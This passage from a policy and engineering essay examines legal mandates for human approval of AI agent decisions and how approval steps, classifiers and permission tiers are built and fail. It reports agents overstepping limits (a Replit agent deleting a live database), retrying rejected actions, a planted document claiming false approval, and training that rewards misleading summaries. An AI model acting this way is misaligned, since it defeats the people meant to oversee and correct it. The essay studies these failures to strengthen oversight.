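The clerk with 72 seconds per file could easily end up in this position. If a family loses its home because of a wrongful refusal, the record shows that she approved it, and her manager can truthfully say that a trained employee made the decision. It is fair to judge her by whether she had the authority, competence, information and time that meaningful involvement requires. An office that relies on her review to avoid the GDPR's restrictions must claim that she had all four. If she lacked any of them, it is unfair for the office to blame her, and the refusal was probably a solely automated decision.

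### The reviewer's responsibility and the organisation's

The simplest protection against this kind of blame is a rule that the organisation stays responsible whoever approved the action. UK consumer law already works this way. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces that law, and its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's actions "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if they bought the agent from another company. The guidance is not law, but it describes legal duties, and breaching them can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

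Suppose a shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund for a broken kettle. The shop is responsible whether the agent acted alone or an employee approved the refusal. Adding an employee does not reduce what the shop owes its customer, so the shop has no reason to add one to absorb liability, though it does have a reason to add one who catches mistakes. The CMA wants someone with appropriate experience to review the agent's exchanges with customers regularly, but it does not ask for a person to approve every refund.

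The employer can still discipline the employee, and the business may have a claim against the agent's supplier. In the United States, Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, likewise reports that a company is liable under consumer protection law for what its agents do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees gaps in liability, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

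The employee comparison is less helpful when the reviewer is the customer. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the forum's four members will work together as use of these agents grows. The members are the CMA, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom. In the DRCF's *Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), dated 16 November, the regulators told ministers what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

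With a personal agent, the nurse buying tyres may be the one who taps "approve". She has no employer to share the blame and probably knows less about the agent than anyone else involved. If the agent's provider could treat her tap as acceptance of every mistake behind the purchase, she would be the liability sponge. A fairer rule would hold her to what the screen showed her, such as the price and the seller, and hold the provider responsible for whatever the agent misread or left out.

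### Penalties and the proof that a reviewer exists

Holding organisations responsible through heavier penalties may improve their reviews only to a limited extent. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models this limit for penalties that companies promise in contracts, not for fines.

In the model, a provider sells work that an AI produces, such as a legal analysis, and says that capable people vouch for it. The customer cannot tell whether this is true. A provider that has such people could prove it by promising a large payment if the work fails, which would be too expensive for a provider without them. But customers can claim the payment only if they can show that the work failed, and they often cannot. This is especially hard when the customer checks the work with an AI built on the same underlying model, which is likely to miss the same errors.

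Suppose the work is worth £100,000 and a customer can prove 51% of failures. To make up for the failures nobody can prove, the provider has to promise to pay about £196,000 for each proven failure. If the courts award only the actual loss of £100,000, customers recover on average about half of their losses, and they can no longer use the promise to tell which providers have real reviewers. Customers then stop paying extra for human review, and providers stop maintaining it.

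English courts may enforce a clause that sets damages above the actual loss if it protects a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that they will treat real human review as such an interest only where promises to pay these damages distinguish good providers from bad ones. Whether the promises do so depends on how much everyone expects the courts to enforce. In Bauer's calibration for England, expectations above about 1.77 times the actual loss rise to four times that loss, while expectations below that level fall until only the actual loss is enforceable. Providers can no longer pay the larger sums if insurers withdraw cover, and if the withdrawal lasts long enough, expectations can fall below the threshold and stay there after cover returns.

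The model suggests that penalties can be too small to prove that the reviewers exist, and that raising them stops helping once they exceed what a provider can pay or a court will enforce. It does not show that heavier penalties make reviewers careless. It also rests on strong assumptions, including that courts either recognise human review as a legitimate interest and enforce the larger sum, or award only the actual loss. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, knows of no judgment that recognises this interest, and accepts that one contrary ruling could refute the model for a whole jurisdiction. The figures are calibrated from a handful of legal sources and earlier modelling, not estimated from data. A computer has checked the core of the mathematics but could not check the assumptions about judges. Companies could avoid the problem by writing the promise as a price adjustment instead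 of a penalty, so the harm is at most the cost of drafting such a contract.

Heavy penalties on individual reviewers could easily backfire. If a benefits clerk had to repay every benefit she wrongly granted but paid nothing for a wrongful refusal, her safest course would be to approve every refusal an AI agent recommended.

### Testing, liability, appeals and audits

Lawmakers also have to weigh mandates against other safeguards, such as testing before use, which is the most efficient way to find a system's common mistakes. Michigan's software was wrong in 85% of the fraud findings it made alone. If officials had checked 50 trial findings by hand before the launch, they could have expected to find about 42 wrong, without anyone having to read 40,000 files.

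Testing doesn't give the applicant a person to talk to, and it works less well if the system changes afterwards. Nannini, Smith and colleagues conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the AI Act. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of what the agent does, which data and systems it uses, and whom it affects.

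Liability for outcomes leaves the organisation free to choose its own precautions. A company that has to pay for every wrongful refusal will hire reviewers if they catch enough mistakes, and spend the money on better software if they do not. That flexibility is attractive because the value of review varies so much. But somebody has to prove the mistake and think it worth suing over, and few people would sue over a refused phone contract. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, will make claims easier by presuming, in some technically complex cases, that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help someone whose only loss is a refused loan.

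Allowing appeals to a person directs human attention to the cases where someone has asked for it. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 applications. Reading every file for ten minutes would take about 1,670 hours. If 5% of the applicants appeal and each appeal gets half an hour, the reviews take 250 hours, and each appellant gets three times as much attention. Appellants can also supply facts that the agent never had and that a clerk reading the agent's summary would not discover. This arrangement disadvantages people who are too ill or busy to appeal, or who do not know that they can.

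Auditors can find patterns that no single reviewer would see, such as an agent that refuses people with foreign qualifications twice as often as others, but they need records and access to do so. The AI Act will require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since a Maryland patient whose blood test Cigna refused to cover waited seven months for an independent reviewer to find in his favour. Access is not guaranteed either. Spain's interior ministry, for example, did not take up Eticas's offer of an internal audit. An audit also helps people who have already been refused only if the office reopens their cases.

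For most reversible decisions, a tested system with regular audits and an easy appeal to someone who can change the result looks better than requiring a person to click to approve every file. The case for a human decision beforehand is strongest where an appeal would come too late, as with urgent surgery or deportation. It is also strong where the people affected are unlikely to appeal.

Even there, Green would require more than an agency's promise that someone will check. The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its reviewers can do the job. The public could then examine that evidence, and the agency could not adopt the system without democratic approval. This would be slow and expensive for minor tools, but it seems proportionate for software that can take away someone's income.

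## How agents are built to obtain a human decision

A legal duty to have a person decide has no effect on an AI agent unless somebody builds the agent to wait. Developers usually do this with an approval step, which for a refusal letter in the benefits office could work like this:

1. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format, which names the tool it would use, the applicant and the text of the letter.
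2. Ordinary program code compares the proposal with a list of rules before anything runs. Under those rules, a refusal needs a person.
3. The system saves the state of the task, including the exact proposal, and pauses.
4. The clerk sees the proposal and the documents behind it, and approves, edits or rejects it.
5. The system records her answer, her identity and the time, and attaches the answer to that one proposal.
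6. If she approved, the system checks that nothing relevant has changed and sends the letter. If she refused, the agent receives her reason and the letter stays unsent.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes the middle of this sequence. OpenAI's toolkit records an interruption instead of running the tool, returns a saved state, and resumes the same run once the developer's application has approved or rejected the action. The toolkit does not guarantee that a person makes that decision. The guide allows "a person or policy" to make it, and its sample program approves every request in a loop without asking anyone. That is reasonable in a short code sample, but an office that copied it would have an approval step that involves no human review.

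### Why the check has to be outside the model

If the agent's language model decided when to ask the clerk, the instruction never to send a refusal without approval would be one of many pieces of text it reads, and other text might contradict it. For example, an uploaded document might claim that a supervisor has already approved the case. That claim cannot influence program code that only compares the proposed action with a list, because the code never reads the document.

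Wang, Li and Tian argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that adding a second model to judge the first does not fully solve the problem, because the same text may mislead both. Fixed rules also make the records easier to check. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), the same proposal in the same circumstances must always get the same ruling, since otherwise nobody can verify from the log that the system applied its policy. Nannini and colleagues give a legal reason as well, treating limits on an agent's privileges, enforced outside the model, as part of the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk agents.

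Rules cannot account for context. For example, whether an agent can safely delete all the temporary files in a folder depends on what the user keeps there, and a model may be better at assessing that. A sensible compromise would let a model send extra cases to the clerk but never release an action that the rules have stopped.

A check placed outside the model can also fail. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models 300 cases in which a person refused an action, and none of the models carried out the refused action. Most of the serious failures were in the ordinary software around the models. Of 59 published workflows for the automation platform n8n, four performed the action after someone had chosen "Reject". Three of these, including one that published a social media post, never checked the answer. The fourth followed its rejection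 path but then wrote "Approved" in the record.

The models' perfect score is still not a good reason to rely on them. Each model was tested on only 100 cases, so the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7%, or about 15 of every 400 letters that a clerk had refused to send.

### Sorting actions into tiers

Developers sort an agent's actions into tiers so that it doesn't have to ask permission for everything. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design that blocks forbidden actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. The system applies the prohibitions first, so no permission can override them. Developers place each action in a tier based on how easily someone could undo it and how much damage it could do. According to the paper, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has five settings, from asking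 before anything dangerous to never asking.

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products in April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve individual actions, 16 let them set limits such as which folders the agent may open, and 14 used written policies. Limits take less of the user's attention than repeated approval requests, but they tend to widen because users click "always allow" and nothing narrows them again. Wang and colleagues link this problem to a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database that it should not have been able to change during development work.

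These tiers resemble the Chinese guidelines' three-way division of decisions, but most mandates do not depend on whether an action is reversible or damaging. Article 22 of the GDPR can cover the refusal of a cheap phone contract, a decision that a rule based on damage would probably leave to the agent. At a Californian health insurer, an agent may approve a knee operation but only a clinician may refuse it, and both decisions might use the same tool with a different value in one field. The rules therefore have to depend on the proposed outcome and who is qualified to approve it, as well as on the tool.

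Developers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling companies' agents, lets the organisation choose between ending the action and holding it. If the action went ahead after a deadline, the person would be "on the loop" (able to intervene) rather than "in the loop" (required to approve). Holding the action is also risky where the law sets a deadline, as it does for health insurers.

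### Saving the task and asking the question

LangGraph, an agent framework from the company LangChain, can pause a task indefinitely because it saves the task's state and reloads it when the answer arrives. But the resumed step restarts from the beginning, so anything the program did in that step before the pause happens twice. If the benefits agent emailed the applicant and then asked for the clerk's approval in the same step, the applicant would get two emails. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them harmless to repeat.

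An agent can pause without involving a person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause by a saved state, a condition that ends it and an optional time limit. In the paper's example, an automatic check meets the condition.

An agent and its tools often come from different companies, which need a common way to ask the user a question. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, changed its method for doing this in July 2026. Under MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the tool's server ends the request by replying that it needs more input. The agent's software then asks the user and resends the request with the answer.

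The server can attach a block of data about the unfinished request, which the agent's software must return unchanged. To prevent misuse, that data should identify the user, expire soon and include a digest (a short code computed from the request's details). An answer about one request then cannot authorise another. Somebody could still submit the same answer twice, so a server that must prevent this has to record which answers it has used.

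Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) distinguishes three user responses: accept, decline and cancel. Closing the window without choosing counts as cancelling, which an office would want to keep separate from a considered refusal. Users must enter passwords and payment details through a separate web page, where the agent's software cannot access them.

*SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, also separates requests for permission from questions the agent asks because it lacks information. This distinction matters for the record, because a clerk who tells the agent which of two addresses is current has not approved any refusal that follows.

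### Tying the answer to one action

Hours may pass between the agent's proposal and the clerk's answer, and the proposal could change in that time. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) prevents this by saving the complete proposal and running exactly that version after approval. For approvals in an outside system, LangChain likewise tells developers that a changed request needs a new job and that an answer must not rewrite the old job.

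The facts can also change after a person approves an action. In *Faramesh* (2026), a control system for agents, an approval updates the system's information, and the system then checks the action against its rules again before releasing it. An experiment by Deng and colleagues shows why this is useful. They approved a bank transfer on condition that a minimum balance remained, then let another payment reduce the balance before the agent continued. The agent framework Agno still made the transfer in all four such cases with each of the three models tested.

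An approved action can do more than the person approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone approves changing an invoice from "pending" to "paid", and the database automatically adds a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, makes the change provisionally, lists everything that changed and compares that list with the approved changes. If the two differ, it reverses everything and blocks later steps that depend on the result. The agent may not write either list, because it would then be checking its own work. In a comparison on 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct execution through and stopped every incorrect change that the researchers tested.

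In the benefits office, ending a family's housing benefit might automatically end their free school meals too. A clerk who had approved only the first change would want the system to stop before the second. But this protection works only while the office can still reverse the change, and a program can't recall a posted letter or a payment that has reached another bank.

### Letting other work continue

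An agent can keep working while a refusal waits until Monday for a human decision. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent gets a reference number for the waiting action, turns to other tasks, and receives a message when the decision arrives. The benefits agent could collect records for the next application, but steps that depend on the refusal, such as closing the case, would have to wait.

Current frameworks often separate these kinds of work badly. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks, five of which can ask for approval before an action. In all five, the request stopped only its own branch of the task, and another action the agent had started in parallel went ahead. Suppose the benefits agent proposes to refuse an application and, at the same time, to tell the landlord about the refusal. If only the refusal needs approval, the landlord gets the message while the clerk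 is still reading the file, and the clerk cannot retract it by rejecting the refusal.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, which works through a task in rounds. During the pause for approval, all 577 parallel actions in the same round as the request took effect, but none of the 331 in later rounds did. LangGraph therefore holds back too little in the round with the request and arguably too much in later rounds, where even harmless work has to wait.

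The leak happens only if the model proposes both actions at once. On tasks that Khan wrote to make this possible, the older model GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time. Still, an office should not base a legal safeguard on how a model usually behaves, because the supplier may replace that model. Giving every consequential action its own check is safer, since the message to the landlord would then also wait for approval.

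Approvals can get lost too. In every test where Deng and colleagues approved two order cancellations in a single reply in Google's ADK framework, only one went through. Another framework, CrewAI, never carried out half of 672 approved actions, because it recorded the approval but did not restart the step. In the benefits office, an applicant could be waiting for money while the file showed that the clerk had approved it. For parallel requests, LangChain advises matching each answer to its request by an identifier.

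### Permissions with a digital signature

Payments need stronger proof of approval because the shop and the bank cannot see what the customer told the agent. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which began at Google, supplies this proof with two digitally signed permissions, one covering what the customer is buying and the other covering the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls these user permissions "mandates", but they are not legal rules.

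If the customer is present, she sees the final basket and price and signs both permissions. Each permission contains a code computed from the shop's signed basket, so it no longer matches the basket if anyone changes the price. If she will be absent, she gives a standing authorisation by signing limits in advance. The nurse could specify winter tyres, a maximum of €300 and a time limit of one week. When the agent finds a set of tyres, it signs that purchase with its own key, and the shop and the payment companies check the purchase against her limits.

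The screen on which the customer signs permissions must not use a language model, which makes it harder for the agent to misrepresent what she is signing. But the agent drafts the permissions, so she still has to read them. Signed receipts complete the record, which the parties can use in a dispute. The record would help show whether the agent exceeded her limits, but not whether those limits were what she meant. A signed permission also does not replace the customer authentication that European payment law requires.

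AP2 is weaker at preventing an agent from using one permission for several purchases. The specification forbids a shopping agent to present a permission again unless the first attempt was rejected. This rule relies on the agent to comply, though the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so payment companies would be wise to keep their own count of each permission's uses. Working groups at FIDO, an industry alliance for authentication standards, will continue to standardise AP2, according to the project's overview.

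### Stopping, undoing and keeping a record

*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, lets its operator pause an agent, resume it, stop it permanently or stop all agents at once. If the operator stops an agent while it is waiting for approval, the request lapses. But the agent's program checks for a stop only between actions, so the control may not interrupt an action already under way. In all five frameworks that Khan tested for a related problem, a tool running in the background could finish its work after the user had received confirmation that the task was cancelled.

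An action is easiest to undo if the developer delays its effect. An office could hold each refusal in an outgoing queue for a day, much as some email programs let people withdraw a message for a few seconds after sending it. For other actions, the developer has to provide a specific correction, such as reinstating a benefit and paying the arrears. If no correction exists, the action should need a person's approval beforehand.

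OpenAI's guide recommends recording both the decision and what happened afterwards, at least for sensitive cybersecurity work. The n8n workflow that wrote "Approved" after a rejection is a good reason to do this everywhere. It also helps if the agent does not write its own log. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a separate layer that handles the agents' communications and produces the audit records. A record can also include evidence that nobody altered the person's answer. AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to the screens people use, leaves room for a signature.

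Even a complete technical log may omit the legal basis for an action. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether somebody validly granted that authority. The benefits office should therefore record the clerk's username, her post and the provision that gives her the power to refuse.

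### Legal reasons and product reasons

Most of the documentation for these tools does not mention a legal requirement. The guides from OpenAI and LangChain do not refer to any law. MCP's stated reasons for its rules on asking users for information are trust, safety and security, and AP2 is meant to secure payments. These are ordinary product concerns, such as protecting customers' files and money.

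The legal reasons appear mainly in research. Nannini and colleagues use what an agent does to work out which EU laws apply to it. An agent that screens CVs falls under the AI Act's high-risk rules and raises questions under Article 22 of the GDPR, while a customer-service agent becomes high-risk if it takes part in credit decisions. Khan mentions that regulators are beginning to expect demonstrable human oversight. However, the spread of approval steps is not evidence that legal mandates caused it.

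Approval steps in agent products are designed mostly to protect whoever uses the agent, which in the benefits case is the office. The guides from OpenAI and LangChain explain how a developer can pause an agent until a person approves its action, but not how an applicant could reach that person. An office that owes applicants human intervention has to build a way for them to request it.

### A design for each mandate

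The table gives the main design that each kind of mandate needs, and how an organisation might build it.

| Mandate | What the design needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on solely automated decisions | A pause before the decision takes effect, with the whole file and the power to change the result | The clerk can open every document, and no refusal goes out while she is away |
| Right to human intervention | A route to a person, and a record from which that person can reconstruct the case | The letter gives a contact, and the office keeps the data, rules and reasons behind the refusal |
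| Decision reserved for an office or profession | An action that the agent has no credentials to perform | Only a physician's account can enter a refusal of care |
| User's final say | A way to stop and undo, with prior approval for irreversible actions | The user can halt the agent and cancel an order before it ships |
| Duty to make a system overseeable | Information and controls built into the product | The screen shows the system's known limits and lets staff reverse its output |

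An approval step is not enough for a reserved decision because the agent's software can still perform the action. A fault like those in the n8n workflows can cause the software to refuse a patient's operation even after the physician has rejected the refusal. If only the physician's account can enter a refusal, the same fault can at worst leave a draft unused. This separation fails if the physician lets the agent use their account, so the insurer must also keep the physician's login away from the agent.

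### One benefit case, with the stops marked

Suppose a man receives housing benefit. An agent compares his file with tax records, finds income he did not declare, and proposes to end the benefit.

Most legal regimes let an agent collect and compare records without human intervention. Canada requires federal departments to include points for human intervention at its two higher impact levels, and a department could place one at this stage by having a clerk confirm that the tax record belongs to the right person.

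A US federal agency would need a check, though not necessarily by a human, before it relied on the match. Rules outside the model would have to block the proposal until the file contained independent verification of the income and the man had received notice and had time to contest it. An "approve" button would not be enough, because a clerk could press it before these conditions were met.

The agent next stops just before the benefit ends. At Canada's two higher levels, a human has to make the final decision. Under the GDPR, a person must genuinely consider the case unless a statute authorises the automated decision and provides safeguards. Even then, a German office would need a person if the decision involved discretion, for example over whether to reclaim earlier payments. Neither the US memorandum on high-impact AI nor China's guidelines on agents would require the agent to stop here.

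After the benefit ends, the man calls to say that the income was his brother's. The clerk who takes the call needs to see which tax entry the agent used and what her colleague saw before approving, and needs the power to restore the payments. In China, the man could refuse to accept the decision if a machine alone had made it. If this were a refused consumer loan in the EU, the customer would also have the right to a human review at this stage.

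A supplier could sell the same agent in all these places and change only the rules it runs under. Luo and Leon-Garcia's design would suit this because it keeps the human checkpoints and permitted actions in a specification separate from the agents. But someone has to translate each law into rules and update them when the law changes. Applying some conditions, such as whether a decision involves discretion, takes legal judgment. When the rules cannot settle the question, the system should send the case to the clerk.

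## Formal compliance and real judgment in agent design

An agent can stop for the clerk wherever the law requires, and so put a human decision on record, yet be designed in a way that leaves her little chance of changing the outcome. This is formal compliance. It can happen without anyone intending it, because an office that wants to save its clerk time will naturally give her a finished letter and one button to press. Wilson and colleagues observe that when a friend keeps someone "in the loop", that person receives information and normally doesn't have to act on it. Some approval screens involve the clerk in roughly that sense.

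### Forms of formal compliance

The most familiar form is a finished draft that needs only a signature. It strains the rule in *Morgan* and California's SB 1120 that whoever decides must consider the case. The clerk would need a reason to refuse if she started with an open file, but with a complete letter in front of her, she needs a reason to depart from it. A finished answer can also look right because the work behind it looks orderly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants checked the answers of a web-browsing agent, and those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

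Batch approval, as Cigna's doctors practised it, is hard to reconcile with the duty to consider each person. Mitchell and colleagues do recommend batches for related actions, because a reviewer can judge the parts of one job better together. A clerk could sensibly approve several changes to one family's benefits at once, but refusing 50 unrelated families with one click has no such advantage.

A broad standing authorisation weakens the final say that the Chinese guidelines give the user. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be the clerk approving a rule once in January, such as "refuse whenever an applicant has undeclared income". If the agent then has to judge whose income it has found, no person has made that judgment for any applicant, even though the record contains a human approval covering all of them.

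Some systems, such as the Home Office's immigration tool, require reviewers to give reasons only when they disagree with the output. This weakens the claim that reviewers have authority to change the result. Calling an output a "recommendation" also blurs what counts as a solely automated decision, since a developer can change the label on a clerk's screen without changing how she works. The Court of Justice did not treat such labels as decisive in SCHUFA.

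Formal compliance is hardest to spot when an early step settles the outcome before anyone reviews it, as when the agent never fetches a medical certificate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that reviewers need to see what an agent did, what it looked for but didn't find, and which sources it never opened. Canada partly addresses this problem by requiring points for human intervention earlier in the process.

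### What users of a coding agent approve

The best data on approvals come from Anthropic's Claude Code, which for a long time asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The high approval rate for commands does not prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. Still, people seem to exercise more judgment over a plan, which they can compare with what they want, than over one command among hundreds.

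Many users reduce the number of permission requests they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40% (described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). The study notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the increase with experience may come from users adjusting the product to suit their preferences.

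To find out whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that checks each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

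The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Having a tester review the commands the classifier let through would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had little reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also does not report what share of safe commands the classifier would have blocked in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

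*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a short command that would run a long script. These numbers cannot show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody reports the sessions that went well.

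### Why more requests can mean less scrutiny

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as a state in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". In the test, testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since people who click through requests quickly also reach the fiftieth sooner.

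Suppose the benefits agent asks the clerk for approval before it opens each of seven records, and again before it sends the refusal. Over 50 cases, she answers 400 requests, but only the 50 to send a refusal can directly deprive someone of money. The other 350 take up part of her day, and she learns from them that "approve" is nearly always the right answer. If the refusal requests look the same as the rest, she is likely to treat them the same way. Removing the 350 requests would make the log look less thorough but would probably improve her review of the refusals.

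Rejecting an agent's request may not stop it from trying again. In interviews with software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit. A clerk who rejects an agent's proposed refusal and gets it back an hour later with a different justification may eventually give in.

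Mitchell and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, that "oversight degrades the overseer" because reviewers' skills fade as they do less of the work themselves. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a supplier trains its agent on user approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, the training rewards confident summaries that leave out awkward details. Reviewers then find even less to question. The paper reviews other research without adding new data, and it presents this loop as a risk rather than a measured effect.

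Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. An experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they will. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch, and participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They missed 43 of 71 such mistakes, and in 34 of those cases they were highly confident that the code was right.

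Participants who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. Skill in the underlying work seemed to matter more. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners resolved 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people respectively. An office should therefore probably choose reviewers for their knowledge of housing benefit rather than their knowledge of the agent.

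Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes. When a correct task came first, they caught only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that an annual training day about the agent's mistakes would not keep a clerk alert through the following week.

Asking people for fewer approvals does not necessarily improve their decisions, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve each of the 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.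 Those who were asked about only ten, because a model had already cleared the routine actions, blocked 53.9%.

The remaining participants first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked to approve. An auditor would find a human approval for 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Participants nevertheless reported a strong sense of control.

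The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for approval fatigue to develop. Yan also added participants to the group with standing rules after random assignment had ended. But the experiment is still a reason not to assume that a clerk with ten requests will examine each more closely than a clerk with 18.

### From code to benefits and credit

Evidence from coding tools applies only partly to benefit or credit decisions. A developer who approves a bad command often damages their own project and finds out quickly. A clerk who approves a wrongful refusal loses nothing and may never hear about it, so she has less reason to look closely. But most coding requests are trivial, while every refusal of a benefit matters, which could make her more careful than the developer. She also usually cannot switch off the approval requests. The 97% approval rate is therefore a poor guide to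 how many refusals a clerk would approve. The finding that people miss hidden mistakes while feeling confident carries over better.

An experiment with court files comes much closer to the clerk's job. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond, a US court can grant the company a default judgment, but staff should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found a defect that should have prevented the judgment in 4% of the cases and an amount that was too high in 10%.

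Worledge and colleagues then had 66 law students review such cases, randomly giving some of them an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant stated whether the case met it and quoted the supporting passage from the court file. Students with the assistant were right more often, by an average of 5.3 percentage points per requirement, and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

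This is encouraging for benefit decisions, which also involve comparing claims with documents. But the students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and the court's staff normally have neither. Most of the requirements were also factual, such as whether the debtor's address matched the records, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions that depend on how someone interprets a vague rule.

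### The case for fewer stops

Anthropic concluded from its data that constant approval requests protected people poorly. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier checks each action, blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and lets the rest proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

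Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work they did in each.

Supporters of fewer stops still want people to pay attention to the agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Approving individual actions is a small part of this oversight. In Anthropic's earlier study, experienced users used automatic approval more but also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared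 with 5% for new users. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, though watching the agent took their attention away from other things.

Where an agent stops for human review matters too. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points, instead of only at the end, cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews each item when the work affects other teams. An office could similarly let its agent fetch records freely, but stop it once to confirm whose records they are and again before a refusal.

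Choosing the right cases for human review can also reduce how many reviews are needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For an office with 400 files, that would mean about 157 reviews with the first system and 118 with the second.

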